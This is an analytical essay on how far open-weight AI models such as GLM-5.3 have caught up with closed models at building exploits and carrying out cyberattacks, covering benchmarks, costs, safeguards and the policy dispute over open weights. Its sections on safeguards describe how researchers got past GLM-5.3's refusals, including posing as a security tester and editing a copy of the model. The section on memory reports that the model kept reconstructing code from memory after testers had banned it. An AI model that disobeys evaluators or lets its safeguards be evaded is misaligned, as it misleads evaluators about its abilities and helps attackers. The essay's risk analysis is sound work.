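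The case for withholding data is strongest for industrial systems. A developer can't put a power station in a container and let a model attack it thousands of times, so plant layouts, control programs and records of how machinery responds are hard to replace. Fixes also arrive slowly, which makes secrecy more valuable. Anthropic's new deadlines include an exception for flaws in critical infrastructure that vendors can't fix in time. But too much secrecy would hurt the people who run the equipment. Cary and Del Rosso report that one Chinese government database practically stopped publishing industrial flaws in 2022, probably because its staff were waiting for patches. Operators who relied on it presumably got less warning.

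Attack transcripts from frontier models are the newest kind of scarce data. A transcript records the commands a model tried, the results and sometimes the model's reasoning, so a weaker model can learn from the transcript of a successful attack. Such transcripts greatly helped Normann and colleagues' small model but added little to gpt-oss, so they seem to help most when the task is narrow and the model learning from them has had little practice at it.

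AI companies can keep their own test records private, hide their models' reasoning from customers, and restrict who may use the strongest models for hacking. But a customer with access can save the commands and results, and anyone can now run GLM-5.3 on their own computer and record it building exploits. Withholding transcripts from the strongest closed models would therefore mainly protect their lead over open models, and might delay a specialist by the few months that lead lasts. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether a model had solved a task or found a loophole in the test.

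Biologists have more time to decide whether to withhold data, because most of the data that Yassif wants to guard does not exist yet, and rules such as Bloomfield and colleagues' data levels could be in place first. AI companies and plant operators have a similar choice about transcripts and industrial data that they have yet to create. Withholding an exploit for an ordinary vulnerability is much less effective, because someone else can often build another from the vendor's fix, whereas a laboratory has to repeat an experiment to get a measurement that another laboratory withheld.

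## Limits inside the model: scale, long tasks and cost

In August 2025, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss failed all five cyber ranges it was tested on. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was building browser exploits. Attackers had much the same public exploit data on both dates, so something else explains most of the difference. The main candidates inside the model are its size, the computing power used to train it, its ability to keep working through a long task, and the cost of running it.

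### Testing for a binding limit

To find the binding limit, change one input, hold the others still and see what moves. In the simplest case, a model is only as capable as its weakest input allows:

capability = min(data, size, training, persistence, budget)

Each term is the difficulty of the hardest attack that its input would support. If the data would support an attack of difficulty 8 but the model's persistence would support only 3, doubling the data doesn't make harder attacks possible. Better persistence does, until it reaches the level of the next-lowest input, which then becomes the limit.

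In practice, the effects of inputs such as model size and training data are hard to separate. A larger model may learn more from the same examples, so size and data can both limit a model at once. Companies also change many things between one model and the next, so most comparisons of published models reveal little about any single input. In Cisco's experiment, one of the cleaner comparisons, switching to a larger model helped more with remote code execution than training the eight-billion-parameter model on thousands of exploits did.

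### Size and training compute

Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is the best natural experiment on the effect of model size. The company changed only the post-training, so the parameter count stayed the same, yet by its own figures the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Size was therefore not what limited GLM-5.2's performance.

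A much smaller model might not do as well. Xiaomi's two flagship models were about equally good at crashing programs, but the larger one built nearly three times as many working exploits. But Le Fil IA reports in *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, though it is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. Anthropic presumably gave the model a known flaw to start from, since Epoch AI's attempts on up-to-date versions of Chrome failed despite costing far more. These results may mean that a model's size limits how much exploit skill it can hold, and that most developers have not yet reached that limit in post-training.

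Training compute is expensive, but mainly for whoever makes the base model. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. If its base model was trained on 27 trillion tokens, as the earlier GLM-5 was, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the training would cost roughly $9 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and post-training.

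Few criminal groups could train such a base model themselves, but they don't need to, because Z.ai releases one for free. Someone who builds a specialist model pays only for the further training, which cost Normann and colleagues about $121 for their four-billion-parameter model. How capable the specialist can become then depends heavily on the quality of the base models others have released.

Size matters more to an attacker who wants to run the model at home. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes, enough for perhaps 30 billion parameters at that precision. Compressing them further would fit twice as many, at some loss of quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2, a model the same size as GLM-5.3, on data-centre chips. Anyone can rent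 such chips, so memory mainly limits where people can run the largest open models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If a specialist model can't be much better than its base model, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models matters a great deal. Researchers usually measure this gap as the number of months between the releases of a closed model and an open-weight model that score about the same.

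The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other was a set of cyber ranges, including one called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish them. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

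Several groups have now measured the lag:

| Assessment | Open model | Measure | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
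| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of their time | 6 to 7 months |

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap narrowed.

The CAISI result comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI combines benchmarks by estimating an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task, based on which models solve which tasks. On a scale like CAISI's, in which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten,

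chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

If a model solves a task half the time, a model with 400 more points would solve it about 91% of the time. This scoring method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, but it reduces many skills to one number.

The lags are less precise than they look. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in cyber and six months behind in general ability. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern. Open models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber. The groups tested different models on different tasks, and the choice of tasks could easily shift a result by one or two months either way.

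### Exploit building as a separate measure

GLM-5.3 looks considerably stronger when judged only on building exploits. Counting back six to seven months from its August announcement gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be chance.

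The two results are compatible because Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of cyber task, while Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws and probably to exploit them. A developer can catch up on one valuable skill well before catching up on the rest.

A model can score fairly well on ExploitBench without ever completing an exploit. Each of the benchmark's 41 tasks supplies a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the fix for the flaw. The model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, and a program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these checks the model passes across all the tasks.

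*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's score is more than half of the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but an attacker who needs a finished exploit would not get one from Kimi K3 on these tasks.

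The setup also affects the scores. CAISI's earlier assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, nearly three points below the later figure. That difference is small compared with the gap to Mythos Preview, but larger than CAISI's stated margin of error.

Closed models have also improved. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives a score of 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai already had access to the same public fixes and archives as everyone else, so more public data would probably not close that gap.

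### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Small models sometimes appear to match frontier models. In April 2026 the security company AISLE showed other models only the code relevant to flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including an open-weight model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

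The test left out the search, which is most of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code), one of which is flawed. A model recognises the flawed function 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If it reads the whole program, it will raise about 500 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is the real flaw is

0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

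The same model would look excellent in a test that showed it only the flawed function, because whoever chose the function had already done the searching.

Whether a function is dangerous can also depend on code elsewhere. Heartbleed's missing length check mattered because the length came from a stranger on the internet. To see that, a reader has to trace the length back through the program to its source. In a large program, that means keeping track of many files and ruling out many plausible leads, which small models do badly. On Cisco's test of finding vulnerable files in whole projects, the small Antares model beat several much larger ones, but all scored poorly.

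AISLE's argument is stronger if the surrounding system can check the alarms easily. A small model could flag 500 functions and leave a program or a larger model to test each one. But someone has to write an input that reaches each suspicious function, and even a crash often doesn't indicate a useful flaw. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the CyberGym researchers had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine new vulnerabilities, though the researchers themselves published a total of ten. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes more work, and models differ most at this step.

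Memory can also make search tests misleading. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This code supplied an early clue in some runs and supported a conclusion the model had already reached in others. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly banned this use of memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway.

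Remembering a program's original code helps a model a great deal in finding a planted flaw, because it can look for what has changed. This helps much less with a real zero-day, since the code it remembers contains the same flaw. Results from planted flaws in well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar code.

The security researcher Noah Lebovic avoided this problem by keeping his ten penetration-testing scenarios unpublished. The targets include a shop, a bank and a camera. For a perfect score, a model has to find and exploit the vulnerability without help, within 5 million or 25 million tokens. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek v4 Flash, the smaller of two new models, worked capably on its own but did not reach a full exploit in any scenario. The larger v4 Pro did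 better but was still weaker than GLM-5.1. All these models are too large for an ordinary gaming computer, so the results give little reason to expect much from a model small enough to run on one.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

An intrusion usually takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. If a task has *n* independent steps and the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, then

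chance of completing the task = *p*^*n*

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |

Two models with 98% and 90% reliability per step would look similar on a test of single steps. Over 30 steps, the first would succeed more than half the time and the second about one time in 25.

The results from The Last Ones fit this pattern. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one run out of ten, while the most reliable closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's comparison completed it in six and seven out of ten. If every step were equally hard, these rates would mean about 93% reliability per step for Kimi K3 and 98% to 99% for the others. A fairly small improvement in everyday reliability would then be enough to close the gap.

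But the steps are not really independent. An agent that notices a failure can often try again. If it can make two independent attempts at each step, 90% reliability per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%. With three attempts, it rises to 97%. The ability to notice and correct a mistake can therefore matter more than avoiding it. Retrying only works if the failure does no lasting harm. A failed attempt in The Last Ones only uses tokens, but on a real network it might lock an account.

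If a model lacks a skill that one step of an attack requires, it will fail however many times it retries, even if it does every other step perfectly. An unnoticed mistake, such as a wrong belief about which machine holds the data, can also make several later steps fail.

GLM-5.2's runs suggest that some steps are much harder than others. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a particular obstacle than errors spread evenly across the steps. AISI cautions that run records don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it could no longer plan and carry out such a long task.

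Researchers could test whether GLM-5.2 was limited by a missing skill or by persistence by starting it just past the step where it stalled. If it then finished the task, the limit was one missing skill. If it stalled again after another dozen steps, even though it could do each of them separately, the limit was persistence.

Comparing the two kinds of AISI test gives indirect evidence that persistence is a limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, an earlier, weaker Anthropic model, on the cyber range The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 also lagged further behind on the range than on narrow tasks. Its lag on narrow tasks was about the same at all four difficulty levels, so harder individual tasks don't seem to explain the difference. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. But the results agree with those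 of Wallace and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss failed on long tasks mostly because of poor general habits.

GLM-5.3 has improved on long tasks but is not reliable at them. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failed approaches. It completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its scripts when they broke.

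### What a run costs

If money were the binding limit, cheaper models would be better attackers, because their users could afford more attempts. The prices certainly differ enough to test this. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI calculated these costs for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range:

| Model | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
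| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far with the same number of tokens, and if it always stalls at the same obstacle, 70 runs will get no further than one. GLM-5.2 also stalled within its budget, which was far less than the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time. More money alone would probably have changed little for these models on this range.

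Cost starts to matter once a model can succeed occasionally. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is too little evidence for a precise success rate. If its true rate is 10% and runs are independent, ten more runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Those ten runs would cost about $460 if each cost about as much as GLM-5.2's, which almost any criminal could afford.

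On simpler tasks, open models already save money. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Hard targets such as browsers can be expensive to attack. GLM-5.3's successful Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, and its failed attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 in total. An attacker can use a browser exploit on many victims, so $1,000 is cheap for one that works, but few attackers could afford to spend $100,000 without knowing whether they would get one. It is also unclear whether a larger budget would have produced a Chrome exploit, since the model may have lacked the skill.

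### How long these limits last

Limits on skill and persistence can disappear quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released one month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once. The best US models still averaged far more, at 28.5 steps. Lebovic saw a similar jump at DeepSeek, whose v3.2 model made no real progress on the ten scenarios, while its successor, v4 Pro, could exploit some of them.

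People can also get more out of the models they already have. DeepSeek v4 Pro tends to approach problems differently from GLM-5.1, so the two often fail on different scenarios. Lebovic took the better of their two results on each one, and together they matched Claude Opus 4.7. If two models succeed with probabilities *a* and *b* and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

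At 50% each, that is 75%. Two models that always failed on the same tasks would gain nothing from working together.

The comparison favours the open models, because they had two attempts and Opus 4.7 had one. A second run of Opus might have restored its lead. Lebovic considers this fair because attackers face a limit on money rather than tokens. One pass through all the scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. That argument is reasonable for anyone on a budget, but the result shows what open models can do for a given price, not that they are as skilled as Opus. Better harnesses could improve the open models' results further, and AISI says it probably underestimated them slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

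Models that fit on a single computer are improving too. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If the same held for exploit building, a gaming computer could run a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. That date may be too early, since the analysis measured general performance, and small models seem to fall furthest behind on long attacks and finished exploits. Normann and colleagues' small model was very reliable, but only at one step of an intrusion.

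AISI also warns that its past measurements don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit building within five months. There is less evidence that open models can carry out complete attacks with many steps. It consists of one successful run of The Last Ones and three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, all in simulated networks.

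## Limits outside the model: targets, safeguards and defenders

The networks that GLM-5.3 broke into were simulated by Irregular, so nobody lost money or data. Doing real harm with a biological model requires a laboratory to make what the model designs. An exploit needs no manufacturing, so the limits on harm in cyber are the supply of vulnerable targets, the safeguards on models, and the work of defenders.

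### The laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

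The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus, a type gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

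| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Even if twice as many people had finished with models as without them, the difference would probably not have been significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a slight handicap to a substantial benefit. People with models also had a higher completion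 rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did worse on assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences or materials. People who used the models requested materials sooner than people who didn't, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it showed them how to do things with their hands.

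Beginners gained much more from language models on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models made no clear difference on one test where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper.

Newer models would probably make fewer of the DNA mistakes, but a real attacker would still have to find a laboratory and obtain the genetic material. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. Rosetta Commons reports that AI tools can design variants that screening software misses. It also reports that when such variants were tested in the laboratory, simple proteins often still worked but enzymes did not.

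### From an exploit to a profit

Someone with a working exploit still has to reach a vulnerable target, avoid detection and find a way to profit. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes this point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) about the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The attack steals files from anyone who opens a particular web page, so the attacker has to get people to open it. Lambert considers this doable, but only one of several steps.

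Criminals buy much of the help they need. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy of payment services, markets for attack tools, and access brokers, who sell entry to networks that someone has already broken into. Police can disrupt these services, but usually not for long. Lawfare, a law and security website, describes an operation against SocGholish, a network that used hacked websites to pass off malware as software updates, and compares such operations to mowing the lawn.

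A simple formula shows how much a cheaper exploit is worth to a criminal. If *n* is the number of vulnerable systems the criminal can reach, *s* the share of them that yield any money, *v* the average takings from each of those, and *c* the cost of the campaign, then

profit = *n* × *s* × *v* − *c*

Suppose a criminal can reach 1,000 systems, 1% of them pay off, and each of those brings in $5,000, for a total of $50,000. If a model cuts the cost of the campaign from $20,000 to $1,000, the profit rises from $30,000 to $49,000. But if defenders also patch half the systems, the profit falls to $24,000, less than the $30,000 the criminal made without the model.

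Cheaper exploits matter more for small targets. A campaign that brings in $10,000 loses money if it costs $20,000 to run but makes money if it costs $1,000. The formula therefore suggests that cheap models will make attacks more numerous before they make them more sophisticated, and that many of the additional attacks will be on targets that criminals used to ignore.

Saxe's main objection to this kind of reasoning is that no single task holds most criminals back. An AI agent that can also move through a network and keep its access would lower the cost of attacks and raise the share that pay off. GLM-5.3 can already do some of this in simulations, though unreliably.

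### Safeguards and vetted access

AI companies can refuse to help attackers, but security testers make the same requests. Anthropic says that developing an exploit or moving through a network is ordinary work for a penetration tester, and that whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. That is hard to establish from a conversation, so Anthropic planned to block such work on its public model Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to only the people it trusts.

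Vetted access is one way to do that. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes similar arrangements at other companies. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon without cyber restrictions. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and Red for work that includes simulated attacks.

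In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 for security specialists, to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. The company says researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits require an ordinary account on the machine, so an outside attacker would first need to gain access some other way.

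These programmes give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the head start is short, since open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in AISI's tests. It only helps if maintainers can fix the flaws in that time.

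Users can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, and can close the accounts of customers who misuse the model.

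Nobody can do either to a model that people have downloaded. Axios reported in August that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. NIST noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

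Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique, whereas their attacks on safeguarded Claude models failed. *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Spanish-language web host Donweb, gives the details. The least successful technique was posing as an authorised security tester, and the most successful was using a copy of the model that the researchers had edited so that it rarely refused. The editing cost about $4,400 in computing and barely affected the model's abilities. Other developers released similar copies within days of the model's release, so an attacker can get one for free.

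The researchers did not run the code GLM-5.3 wrote, so this test measured whether the model would agree to help, not whether its help would work. Together with the separate evidence that GLM-5.3 can build exploits, the test is still good evidence that the model's safeguards will stop very few determined attackers.

Restrictions on closed models are still useful because those models remain better at building exploits. An attacker without access to them has to use a somewhat weaker model.

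### How defenders use the same data and models

Defenders can also use the public archives, without training a model. A hospital's security staff can compare new CVE records with a list of their software, then use a scanner template to find the vulnerable machines. They can also check CISA's much shorter list of exploited flaws to decide what to fix first. If they can't install a fix immediately, they can block the vulnerable feature or use a public detection rule to watch for attacks.

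Defenders can also use the same AI models as attackers. eWeek reports that Z.ai launched a public ledger alongside GLM-5.3, listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

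Open weights are particularly useful to defenders who lack vetted access, because safeguards can block their work. The safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none. A small company investigating a break-in might meet the same refusals.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, and points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) attributes the delay to old systems that other software depends on, such as the Windows XP still running at some airports, and to the committees that must approve changes in many organisations. Attackers need no approval, and a model can build and test exploits for them while they do something else.

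Defenders can deploy a software fix more easily than public health officials can protect people from a new virus. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, copying the fix costs almost nothing, and an automatic update can reach most users within days. When Mozilla fixed the second vulnerability in Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, the attack stopped working against everyone who updated. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until December. Health workers then had to inject billions of doses while the virus kept changing.

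This is a reason to be more relaxed about public exploit data than about data on dangerous pathogens. It is a weaker reason for systems that are hard to update. Thieves, for example, were still exploiting React2Shell almost a year after the fix. A fix also can't recover stolen data.

### Attacks in 2026

In June 2026, criminals could already run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, but the exploits and malware made with AI and used in real attacks were mostly poor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The same month, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer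 restrict powerful hacking models to people with good intentions.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

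Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the timing is consistent with the model having contributed to the rise. But the NCSC does not single out GLM-5.3, and attackers also use illicitly resold access to get around the restrictions on models they can't download. The NCSC's judgement also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it would underrepresent attackers who used unknown flaws and covered their tracks. Good practice is least likely to stop those attackers.

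The rise is what one would expect if models had made ordinary attacks easier. If nearly all the attacks were preventable, most attackers are probably succeeding because organisations have left known weaknesses open, rather than because the attackers have exploits nobody else could build. That is somewhat reassuring, but many of those organisations have been told for years to patch, and they now have less time to do it.

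*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) is more alarming, comparing the situation to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its list of recent events includes the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a series of break-ins at technology companies, a halt to US flights that it attributes to a router upgrade, and an outage at the National Security Agency during another upgrade. The last two were not attacks, and the list doesn't establish that AI caused the others. Thieves were also stealing large amounts of cryptocurrency well before such models existed.

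### The dispute over open weights

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They had evidence that the model builds exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview and that its safeguards are easy to remove. They also ran a more realistic test, described in Donweb's post. In one day, with less than an hour of an expert's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

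This is strong evidence of what attackers can do with GLM-5.3, but it provides little information about what they have done with it. The expert in the browser test may also have contributed more than an hour of attention suggests, because someone who knows where to look can steer a model away from many unproductive approaches. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders, but do not estimate which side gains more.

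Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A commercial motive is a reason to be cautious about the policies the companies recommend, but it does not make the test results wrong.

Lambert has long been sceptical of such warnings. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, argued that open models keep up better on benchmarks than in varied real work, but conceded that the case against an open model with Mythos-level hacking skill was more serious than earlier scares. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed.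 Lambert argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, and that it would have led to more incidents by accelerating existing trends, without a sudden jump in risk.

Lambert also observed that most public reports linking attacks to AI name closed models, but such reports would underrepresent open models even if attackers used both equally often. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how customers use their models, and they publish reports on misuse. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no company has a record of it, and investigators may never learn which model wrote the code they find.

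A month is also a short time. Attackers have to learn to use a new model, choose targets and break in. Victims often take weeks or months to discover an intrusion, and longer to disclose it. Lambert accepted that the real answer would take years to emerge and admitted having much to learn about how cybersecurity works.

So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October, including PHP2Shell and a separate disclosure about GitLab (a software development platform), that people began calling the month "Black October". On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it". Lambert now thought "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability without exaggerating. But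 Lambert still saw evidence only that technology companies were having to work much harder, not that public infrastructure was failing.

Anthropic's claim is about capability and Lambert's is about harm, so both could be right if attackers are slow to use what they have or defenders respond well. The NCSC's report, which came out after Lambert's second post, gives some support to each. Attackers seem to be benefiting from cheap models, as Anthropic warned, but so far the result looks more like the acceleration Lambert described than a new kind of threat.

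They also make different comparisons. Lambert judges GLM-5.3 against predictions of disaster, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". By that standard, a rise in ordinary attacks counts as good news. For a hospital that loses its records to one of those attacks, the relevant comparison is with what would have happened had the model not been available. Nobody has measured that difference. Measuring it would require knowing which attacks relied on an open model and whether the attackers could have managed without it.

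Policy on open weights depends partly on whether restrictions can still work. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on strengthening their own and companies' systems. Papadatos thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. It is too late to restrict GLM-5.3 because people already have copies, but developers of stronger models can still choose whether to release the weights and how much time to give defenders first.
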